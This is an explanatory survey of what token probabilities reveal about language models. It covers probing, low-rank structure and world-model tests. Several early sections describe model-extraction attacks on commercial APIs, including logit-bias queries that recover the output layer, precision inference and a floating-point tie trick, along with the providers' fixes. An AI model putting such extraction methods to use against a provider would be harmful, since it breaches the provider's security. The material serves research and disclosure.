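The network's output is zero up to x = 3 and then rises with a slope of 10. A user who tries enough values of x can find the bend and the slope, but can't tell this network from 10 · max(0, x − 3), which gives the same output for every x. With several inputs, the user can also work out the ratios between a unit's weights from the slopes in different directions. The scale of each unit and the order of the units remain unknown, which matters about as little as G does for the output layer.

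Carlini and colleagues review the history of this work. In 2019, Milli and colleagues showed that a user who can obtain a two-layer ReLU network's slopes can copy the network almost bit for bit. A year later, Jagielski and colleagues found that outputs alone were enough, because a user can estimate a slope by comparing the outputs for two nearby inputs. Others then extended the method to deeper networks.

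These results are compatible with those from the modular addition networks, in which different circuits gave identical answers, because users can test a ReLU network more finely. A modular addition network accepts only 3,481 questions, while a ReLU network accepts any number as input, so its user can approach a bend as closely as the arithmetic allows. The user must also know the architecture. Language models offer neither advantage in full, since prompts consist of whole tokens, which users can't adjust by tiny amounts. They also contain attention and normalisation, often use smooth functions without sharp bends, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers have copied this way. Their APIs also return rounded numbers.

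### What rounding reveals

Rounding makes the width harder to measure, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues used it to infer how many bits a model used for its logits from a single API response, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, presented in 2026. Logits can be stored in several formats. FP32 uses 32 bits and has very fine steps, while BF16 uses 16 bits and has steps of about 0.008 for numbers near 1. APIs usually return logprobs in FP32, whatever format the logits had.

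To find the original format, the researchers looked for the constant that softmax had subtracted. Their blog post, *precision extraction*, gives an example with logprobs of −1.012399, −2.371774 and −2.828806. Adding 3.137399 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.308594, which are all BF16 values to within rounding. BF16 has only 65,536 values, so the first logprob leaves at most 65,536 candidates for the constant. Each further logprob rules out the candidates that, when added to it, give a number between two BF16 values. If a candidate fits all 20 logprobs, a coincidence is very unlikely. The program tries the coarsest formats first and reports FP32 if nothing fits.

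The researchers tested 100 prompts per model. They classified GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models as FP32 every time. They classified GPT-4o as BF16 in 97% of cases and GPT-4.1 as BF16 in all of them. OpenAI and Google have not confirmed these results.

The BF16 results are the stronger evidence, since logits in a finer format would rarely fall on the BF16 grid by chance. The FP32 results could also come from a provider that computed BF16 logits and then rescaled them in FP32, or from one that used an unusual format the program doesn't test. Neither result applies to the whole model, because the layers below may use other formats. The method also confused two 8-bit formats in 11% of trials with known answers, because a different constant sometimes made the same logprobs fit the coarser format.

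Rounding can also reveal part of W that exact arithmetic would hide. Adding the same row of numbers to every row of W raises all the logits for a prompt by the same amount, and softmax cancels the change, so even perfect logprobs leave this shared row unknown. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers it from the chosen tokens alone, using the fact that FP32 numbers just above 32 are twice as far apart as those just below it. For example, two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as two with 29.875 and 27.875. If a user adds 2 to the first logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second, the first pair lands at 32, where rounding can erase the tiny difference and produce a tie. The second pair lands just below 32, where the difference survives and the second token wins.

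With many such queries, Chen and Gong copied the complete output layer of a model with 260,000 parameters, still up to an unknown G. They also recovered individual logits from larger open models of up to 4 billion parameters. They did all of this on systems they controlled. The method requires logit bias, stable arithmetic and a known order of operations. Subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias defeated it in their tests.

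### Recognising an update

Finlayson and colleagues also proposed using the output layer to monitor a model over time. All the logits a model can produce lie in a d-dimensional space, which they call the model's image. This space depends on W. In the five-colour model, the logit for "green" is always the sum of the logits for "red" and "blue". A later output that broke this rule would show that W had changed.

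They tested the idea on saved training stages of Pythia-70M, another small open model. An output from step 120,000 fitted the image of that stage, but not those of the stages just before and after it. From this they drew up a guide to what different changes mean:

| Observed change | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| New logits, same image | New hidden prompt, or an update to part of the model |
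| Image differs by a low-rank matrix | LoRA update |
| New image | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model by adding a low-rank matrix to some of its weights.

The inference in the last row is the most reliable because a new hidden prompt cannot change W, although the provider may have switched to a different model. The first row covers only the prompts that the user has tried. The second row lists two causes, and the user can't tell from the logits which one occurred. A LoRA update also belongs in that row if it leaves the output layer unchanged, and the researchers had no efficient way to detect one that changes that layer.

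### How providers closed the route

Carlini's team discovered the attack in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports that both companies restricted requests that combined logit bias with logprobs. This made the attack much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

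OpenAI's customers noticed the change within days. On the company's developer forum, a user reported in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned logprobs. In another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user found that the API had begun to return 20 logprobs instead of 5. Ordinary requests now gave more information, but users could no longer choose which tokens to see, and the rank argument only works with logprobs for the same tokens on every prompt. Researchers have since found ways to estimate width under these limits, but with much larger errors.

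Logprobs became less available with reasoning models. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, such models have lacked them since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could still get some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, but requests for two or more alternatives per token often returned a server error.

The two teams disagreed about whether providers should have restricted access. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw. Finlayson and colleagues argued that it was useful, because customers could use the image to check which model they were paying for, and that knowing the width would not help a competitor build a better model.

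## Token probabilities as a probe of what a model represents

The rank of the logits gives the size of a hidden state but not its content. Researchers with white-box access often study the content by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. For example, a probe might predict whether the subject of an unfinished sentence is singular or plural. If it does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about grammatical number. A user who has all the logits can run the same test on the last hidden state without seeing any activations.

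### From hidden-state probes to logit probes

A linear probe on the last hidden state h computes a score

s = a · h + b

and predicts "plural" if the score is positive. Training sets the numbers in a and b. Suppose W has full column rank, so that all its columns are independent. Anyone who knew W could then work backwards from the logits z = Wh to the hidden state:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

Substituting this into the score gives

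s = u · z + b, with u = W(WᵀW)⁻¹a

Every linear probe on the last hidden state has a counterpart on the logits that gives the same score for every prompt. Conversely, every linear probe u on the logits matches the probe Wᵀu on the hidden state, since u · Wh = (Wᵀu) · h. The user needs neither W nor the copy WG from the previous section, because they can find u directly by training on labelled examples.

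Logprobs lose some of this information because softmax shifts all the logits for a prompt by the same amount, and that amount varies between prompts. In the five-colour model of the previous section, the logit of "red" equals the first number in the hidden state, but its logprob does not. The difference between two logprobs still equals the difference between their logits, because the shift cancels. The logit of "green" is the sum of both hidden numbers and the logit of "blue" is the second, so the logprob of "green" minus the logprob of "blue" gives the first. *All or None* (2024) uses the same cancellation in a proof about linear probes. The method works for every probe unless moving the hidden state in some direction raises all the logits equally, since the logprobs then don't change along that direction.

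Rounding also hides directions the model uses only weakly, such as the dozen or so in GPT-2 Small. But the largest loss comes from the tokens an API leaves out. Twenty logprobs give 19 independent differences, far too few to determine a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The top 20 tokens also change from prompt to prompt, while a probe requires the same tokens every time.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, simulated an API that returns only the largest logits. They gave every missing token the smallest visible logit, which is an upper limit on its true value. The resulting logit vector does not equal Wh, so probes trained on it no longer exactly match probes trained on the hidden state.

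They also compared probes on different numbers of logits. They showed pictures to three open models, asked whether a certain object was present and required a one-word answer. Linear probes on the hidden states could predict almost everything about the picture except the object's exact position. The logits of "yes" and "no" alone mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as added noise. With more logits, the probes could also predict details that the question never mentioned, such as the size and material of a blue sphere. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that information is available, not that the model uses it.

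### What different outputs imply about earlier layers

The derivation covers only the last hidden state, but a weaker inference reaches further down. Call a set of activations a complete cut if the rest of the network computes the output from that set alone. The hidden states of all the tokens after layer 10 form a complete cut. The last token's state after layer 10 does not, because attention in layer 11 can still bring in information from the other tokens. Let c(x) be the activations at a complete cut for prompt x, and let F stand for everything the network does afterwards. Then the output probabilities are

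p(x) = F(c(x))

If two prompts produce different probabilities, their activations differ at every complete cut, because equal activations at any such cut would produce equal probabilities. This assumes that the same model served both requests and that the difference in probabilities is larger than the server's noise.

Equal probabilities don't imply equal activations, because F can map different activations to the same output. For example, an ideal Clock network produces the same 59 logits for 9 + 2 and 48 + 22, although the embeddings of the inputs differ. But if W meets the conditions above, identical and complete logprobs do imply identical last hidden states.

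The same reasoning applies to properties. If a probe on the logprobs predicts grammatical number with 95% accuracy, some classifier on the activations at any complete cut must do at least as well, because the remaining layers followed by the probe form such a classifier. This result is weak because the embeddings also form a complete cut, and they contain the whole prompt, so we would expect the information to be there. The classifier may also have to be as complicated as the layers it replaces, and a linear probe on the same activations could fail.

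*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the use of linear probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" to black and white, so a user who saw only the model's move probabilities could not have told which description the fourth layer used.

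Token probabilities can therefore support two kinds of claim about activations. With enough logprobs, a user can establish that a property is linearly readable from the last hidden state. Any reliable difference in output is enough to establish that the activations differ at every complete cut. Neither claim concerns where or how the network computes the property. Two networks can use different layers to compute whether a subject is singular or plural and still produce the same last hidden state for every prompt, in which case no probe trained on logprobs can distinguish them.

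*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) states a related theorem for two models with the same width and vocabulary. If the models give identical probabilities for every prompt, and one of them uses all its dimensions in both its hidden states and its output layer, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. The earlier layers can differ in number and architecture.

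The theorem requires identical probabilities, and nearly identical ones can be much less informative. Researchers often compare models by their KL divergence, a measure that gives little weight to differences in very unlikely tokens. Two models can have a KL divergence close to zero and still have last hidden states that no linear map would bring into line, because changes to the least likely tokens barely affect the measure. Nielsen and colleagues prove that

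D² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) · KL

where D is the distance between the two models' logits and τ is a probability that neither model goes below for any token. A small D does guarantee similar hidden states. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/128,000, which makes the factor in front of KL at least 70 million. A user who sees 20 logprobs per prompt has the same difficulty, since the unlikely tokens are the ones that the API leaves out.

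### Measuring probabilities and asking questions

A user can also compare the probabilities of two chosen words without training a probe. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that follows subject-verb agreement should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The difference between the two logprobs is a linear probe on the last hidden state, whose weights the experimenter sets by choosing the words.

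In the early 2020s, many researchers instead asked models questions about language. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether the two methods agree. They used three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, all now long outdated.

| Task | Material | Direct measurement |
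|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple sentences, 222 news items | Probability of the actual last word |
| Choose the more plausible word | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which word is more probable |
| Judge single sentences | 735 pairs, such as "Every child has/have studied" | Which sentence is more probable |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable |

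They also wrote three prompts for each task that phrased it as a question or an instruction. One asked whether a sentence was good English, and they compared the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No".

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when a prompt instructed it to. Direct measurement and prompting also agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from plain word prediction. Every model that had performed above chance on single sentences did better when it was shown both sentences together.

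The direct measurement probes the hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet", while the question probes the state after a longer text that contains those words. To answer well, the model has to process the sentence and also report on it, and a wrong answer can come from either step. Hu and Levy concluded that failures on such questions aren't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. Other researchers had relied on such failures, including Dentella and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 to judge whether sentences were grammatical and inferred that it didn't understand even common words.

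Hu and Levy suggest applying linguists' distinction between competence and performance to language models, with the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. Roni Katzir had rejected this distinction for models. He argued that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but more time would not help a model, so its mistakes show what it lacks. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples in the prompt, or written reasoning before the answer, can correct a model's errors. This is good evidence that a single wrong answer understates what a model can do, but weaker evidence that sentence probabilities measure competence, since they are outputs too. A model's preference for "are" when the subject is "keys" could come from a general rule about subjects or from how often "keys" appears near "are". Only sentences where these two explanations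 predict different words can distinguish them.

### Predicting errors without explaining them

A model's answers to questions can be useful even if they aren't true. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) let a model answer a test question, then asked it roughly 50 yes/no questions about the answer or the model itself. Some were relevant, such as "Are you sure?", and others were not, such as "Can you create images?" They recorded the probability of "yes" for each question. A linear classifier used these probabilities and a few measures of the model's confidence to predict whether the original answer was correct.

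They compared this with two white-box classifiers, one trained on the hidden state at the last token and one on all the logits. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Follow-up questions | Hidden state | All logits |
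|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| BoolQ | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| WinoGrande | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DHate | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The two white-box columns are close, as expected from the derivation for the last layer. Across three sizes of Llama 3 and the five benchmarks with fixed answer options, the scores differed by less than 0.01 in 13 of 15 cases. On Natural Questions, which has open answers, the gap reached 0.09. The derivation guarantees that a matching logit probe exists, but not that training will find it. Sam and colleagues trained on at most 5,000 examples per benchmark, while a probe on all the logits has a weight for every token in the vocabulary.

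The white-box classifiers used one hidden state, whereas each follow-up question made the model process the answer again and produced a new one. This is how outputs could beat activations even though the model computes its outputs from them. The result shows that these questions were a better source of evidence than one hidden state. But a researcher with the weights could ask the same questions and also record the activations, so the result does not show that black-box access is better than white-box access.

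The advantage was also smaller on closed models. On Natural Questions, the method scored 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, slightly worse than simpler methods that sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 0.77 and 0.73 and beat every other method tested.

Sam and colleagues also replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, including one about rain on a window. The classifier usually did worse but could still predict errors. The probability of "yes" after a sentence about rain varies with correctness even though it isn't a judgment about the previous answer, and the same may be true of the probability of "yes" after "Are you sure?" Sam and colleagues therefore treat the responses as abstract inputs to a classifier and don't offer them as explanations.

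Suppose the classifier flags "Sydney" as a wrong answer to a question about the capital of Australia. The model may never have learned the right answer, it may have misread the question, or it may have followed a hidden instruction to answer wrongly. The classifier can correctly flag the error in all three cases without distinguishing between them.

Researchers can use token probabilities to identify the cause of an error if they have labelled examples. Sam and colleagues instructed GPT models either to help or to answer incorrectly, and trained a classifier to tell the two conditions apart. On BoolQ, the classifier was 87% accurate for GPT-3.5 and 93% accurate for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had labels because they had created the cause themselves. A user facing an unexplained error in a commercial model has no such labels and would have to test each suspected cause separately, for instance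 by adding a fact the model may lack to the prompt and checking whether the error disappears.

### Low rank across whole continuations

The width measurements in the previous section used the logits for one token after each prompt. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the matrix to longer continuations. Each row is a history, such as the start of a Wikipedia passage, and each column is a continuation paired with a possible next token. Each entry is that token's logit after the history and continuation, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The paper uses up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, with 50 likely tokens for each continuation.

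The width of the model doesn't limit the rank of this matrix. For example, the logits of a model of width 1 are always a multiple of one fixed list of numbers, but the multiple can be different for every pair of history and continuation. With a thousand histories and a thousand continuations, these multiples could form any thousand-by-thousand matrix, including one of rank 1,000.

Yet the matrices from trained models were fairly close to low rank. The i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^−α. For a given accuracy, the rank needed to approximate such a matrix grows with the matrix if α is below 0.5, but a fixed rank is enough if α is above 0.5. Golowich and colleagues measured an α of 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model, and 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training. They found similar structure in small Llama and Gemma models and in Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

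This is evidence of low rank only in a loose sense. The measured exponent was barely above the threshold and tended to fall slightly as the matrices grew. In a follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), the same researchers found that the average error of the best approximation for OLMo2-1b fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error requires a rank about a thousand times higher.

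Even so, Golowich and colleagues were able to use this structure to generate text. They wrote the row for a target prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts, then generated a continuation by combining the model's logits for those other prompts with the same weights. This worked to some extent even when the other prompts were random jumbles of tokens. One such continuation, for a target prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma, mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa. They still had to query the target prompt to find the weights.

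If the rank is exactly d or less, the model is equivalent to a much simpler network, an input-switched affine network. This network keeps a state x of d numbers and has no attention or feed-forward layers. At each step t it computes

logits = Bₜ xₜ₋₁

draws a token y from the softmax of these logits, and updates its state with a matrix that depends on that token:

xₜ = A(y, t) xₜ₋₁

Low rank leads to such a network because the rows of some d histories can be combined to give every other row. The network's state holds the d weights that give the current history's row. Adding a given token turns each of the d histories into a longer one, whose row is again a weighted sum of the same d rows, so a fixed matrix can convert the old weights into new ones. Conversely, such a network's logits after any given continuation are a fixed matrix times the state at the end of the history, so a state of d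 numbers limits the rank to d. The proof requires logits with their average removed, because the constant that softmax subtracts isn't a linear function of the state.

The equivalence concerns the function from prompts to probabilities, not the circuit that computes it. For example, a model might write 20 random bits and then usually write their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Its logit rank is at most 2, because the bits so far affect later probabilities only through their parity. The simple network updates the parity after every bit. A transformer could instead compute it only at the end, by counting all the ones at once through attention. The matrix of histories and continuations is the same for both.

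The follow-up paper uses this to copy models. It proves that an algorithm with access to logits can learn an approximate copy of any model whose logit rank is low enough, although the proof requires the error to fall faster with rank than it did for OLMo2-1b. The researchers ran a simplified version on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and obtained a copy of rank 4,000. The copy's text can be incoherent. In one story, an unhappy bear cub "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The copy imitates some of the original's behaviour but does not reproduce any of its attention or feed-forward layers.

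## World models inferred from a taxi model's choices

The continuations a model allows after different histories can also show what it has learned about its subject. Researchers call this knowledge a world model. Some use the term for a representation of the current state, such as the positions of the pieces on a board, and others use it for a rule that predicts how each action changes the state. Navigating a city takes both, since a driver has to know where the car is and where each turn leads.

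In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers had learned the street map of Manhattan from lists of directions.

### Nearly perfect turns

The researchers' map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training route consisted of an origin, a destination, and a series of compass directions, such as "N, NW, E", followed by an end marker. A model with 89 million parameters was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides in early 2014. Two other models had 1.5 billion parameters each. One was trained on 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and the other on 91 million random walks.

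All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their most likely next turns were legal. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, even for pairs of endpoints they had not seen in training, and the shortest-route model found the shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe on the last layer identified the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases.

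But a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

### Two tests based on continuations

The researchers based stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about machines with finitely many states. In the simplest machine for a given set of legal sequences, any two states have at least one continuation that is legal from one state and illegal from the other.

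Take an invented town with four junctions. A lies west of B, C lies south of B, and D lies west of C. Two-way streets join A to B, B to C and C to D, but no street joins A to D. Three routes from B give the following possibilities:

| Route from B | Ends at | Legal next turn | Legal next two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| west | A | east | east–west, east–south |
| south, north, west | A | east | east–west, east–south |
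| south, west | D | east | east–west, east–north |

Two of these routes end at A, so a model that has learned the town must allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues call this compression. Such a model must also allow "east, south" at A and reject it at D, which they call distinction. A test of single turns would not detect a model that confused A with D, because "east" is the only legal turn at each junction.

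In the taxi tests, a model counted as allowing a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1%. To test compression, the researchers took two routes to the same intersection with the same destination, generated 30 continuations after one route, and checked whether the model allowed them after the other. The model failed if it rejected any of them. For distinction, recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real. The true map would score 1 on every measure.

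| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always distinguished different places, but half the time it also distinguished between routes to the same place. The second result depends heavily on the 1% threshold. For example, a turn counts as a failure if its probability is 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. In a smaller run with a threshold of 0.01%, the same model scored 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97. No threshold gives a perfect result, as the researchers argue, since at one in a million the model's distinction recall fell to 0.11. But 0.79 suggests a much better model than 0.50 does.

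The tests also work on text alone. Vafa and colleagues gave language models different sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements for three people, then asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4, which is long outdated, solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall.

### An impossible map and a few detours

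To see what map the outputs implied, the researchers generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of endpoints. A program drew real streets wherever a route fitted them and added a false street only where a route made an illegal turn. For the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers instead put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the map was much closer to the real one.

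They then forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of the models' routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
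| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When the replacement was instead the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the random-walk model's score at 75% fell to 0.51.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map". The outputs show that the models' behaviour doesn't match the map, but not that the networks lack a correct map, because a network with a correct map and a wrong estimate of the taxi's position could have produced the same outputs. In the four-junction town, such a network might estimate that a taxi at B is at C, and output "north". The program would then draw a street running north from B, where none exists. The comparison with random errors doesn't rule this out, because position errors can follow a pattern.

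### A map inside the taxi model

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found evidence of such a network. For each intersection, they computed a direction in the hidden state from the average activations when the taxi was there. At layer 18, these directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

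The researchers also changed the activations to test whether the network used this information. When they moved the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next turn led to the destination in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. This is a weak test, because one success per intersection was enough. To test for streets, they inserted the activation direction for one intersection, supplied a turn and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. The evidence that the network encodes intersections is therefore stronger than the evidence that it encodes every connection between them.

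Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to overlap between these directions. The 4,516 directions occupy a small part of the network's hidden state, with 90% of their variation in 244 of the 1,600 dimensions, so a signal for one intersection partly activates others. The signal for the true position weakens late in a ride if the destination is still far away. Such rides were rare in training but more common in the mapping test, where destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of those rides. Removing the interfering signals reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63–90%, depending on the type of failure.

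This also changes how to interpret the compression test. Different outputs imply different activations somewhere in the network, but the difference need not be in the encoded position. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed the test. In every pair, the activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The failures came later, as the continuations led into the long rides on which the model loses track of its position. Moving the destination further away without changing the routes lowered the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167.

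The random-walk model had the best scores in the original study, so these findings may not apply to the two models that failed after a few detours. It also made only one pass through its training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance on the taxi task generally keeps improving after the first pass, and that adding layers helps substantially. The tests are still used as a benchmark, for example in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses them to evaluate a new training method.

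### Boards inside game-playing networks

Earlier support for the idea that activations can hold a map came from Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over their opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a transformer trained only on lists of moves. Non-linear probes could read the state of the board from its activations. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), these probes misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% in an untrained network, so the probes alone can't account for the result.

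In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), shifting the activations that represent an empty square towards "mine" made the network predict moves that would be legal if the current player had a disc there. This is evidence that the network uses its board representation to choose moves.

Vafa and colleagues ran their output tests on two of Li's networks. The one trained on artificial games scored 0.98 for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and rarely completed a valid game once 10% of its moves were replaced. Yet probes could read the board well in both. The failed test shows that the championship network's moves don't depend consistently on the board, but not that the board is missing from its activations. Passing the test wouldn't show that a network stores the whole board either, because it could use a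 separate set of rules for each square to decide whether a move there is legal, and still allow the right continuations.

A board position that can be read from inside a model may also have little effect on the model's moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models, the best of which made legal moves 99.98% of the time on test games. They played against the models, always choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of these games. One trained on 16 million human games did so in 39% of games, and in 86% when the game began with 60 random moves. Playing the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, as in the taxi study's detours, was generally no more effective than playing random legal moves.

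The researchers also chose moves that would make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. When this led the human-games model to make an illegal move, the move was legal on the board read by the probe in only 19% of cases. In the other 81%, the last layer contained enough information to show the move was illegal, but the model made it anyway. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board has no causal role in most of their models. But they probed only the last layer, so earlier layers may have used the board to choose a move. The taxi and Othello experiments are stronger evidence on this point because they changed activations in earlier layers and observed the effect.

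### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force. Both give the same orbit for a planet orbiting a much heavier sun, so a network's accurate predictions of orbits can't show which description it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by retraining such a network on a new task.

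They first trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of their variation. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples to do this. Its predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas found a different law in each sample of solar systems. One was

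F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

in which distance plays no part. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

The full version of this test requires fine-tuning a model separately on 100 small datasets, which a user who can only send prompts can't do. For OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers instead put the data in the prompt. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces, and asked for the values at the other positions. Most of the answers were poor. This is weak evidence about what the models had learned, because a model could know Newton's law and still not recognise the numbers as forces.

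Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbital network failed largely because of how it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network therefore began training with no information that neighbouring intervals were close together, and it learned their order only roughly. Without accurate positions, it had little chance of computing r.

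Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make long predictions stable. With a long context, their transformer learned to fit ellipses. When they restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. Newton's law needs only two earlier positions, because for a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

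where r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and GM is a constant that sets the strength of gravity. Transformers can therefore learn either description, depending on how much of the past they can attend to. The 2025 result still holds for the network that Vafa's team trained, but not for transformers in general.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong ones had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi model, which encodes intersections with the same legal turns along similar directions. A network that confuses two such intersections will often still make a legal next move, so legal moves are especially poor evidence of which intersection it has encoded.

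### Reading an environment from an agent's choices

While the taxi study inferred a faulty map from a model's choices, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal an accurate model of its environment. The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions;
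- the probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, and accepts goals that consist of up to n steps in order, including either-or goals;
- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's policy, meaning its choice for every history and goal, then determines an estimate P̂ with

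|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof obtains this estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent must step left or right, then press the button ten times. It succeeds if it stepped left and the door opens at most k times, or if it stepped right and the door opens more than k times. Its first step therefore shows which outcome it is betting on.

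With k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, so the best choice is to step right. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so the best choice is to step left. The agent switches at 7, so the estimate is (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. Ten presses count as a goal of 21 steps, and for a perfect agent the theorem limits the error to 0.14. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the limit is 0.20 with ten presses and 0.06 with 100. Even a fairly unreliable agent's choices therefore give an accurate estimate of the probability if the agent can handle long goals.

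However, agents that care only about the next state can make optimal choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities of reaching each state. If every action leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, any choice is optimal, whatever those probabilities are.

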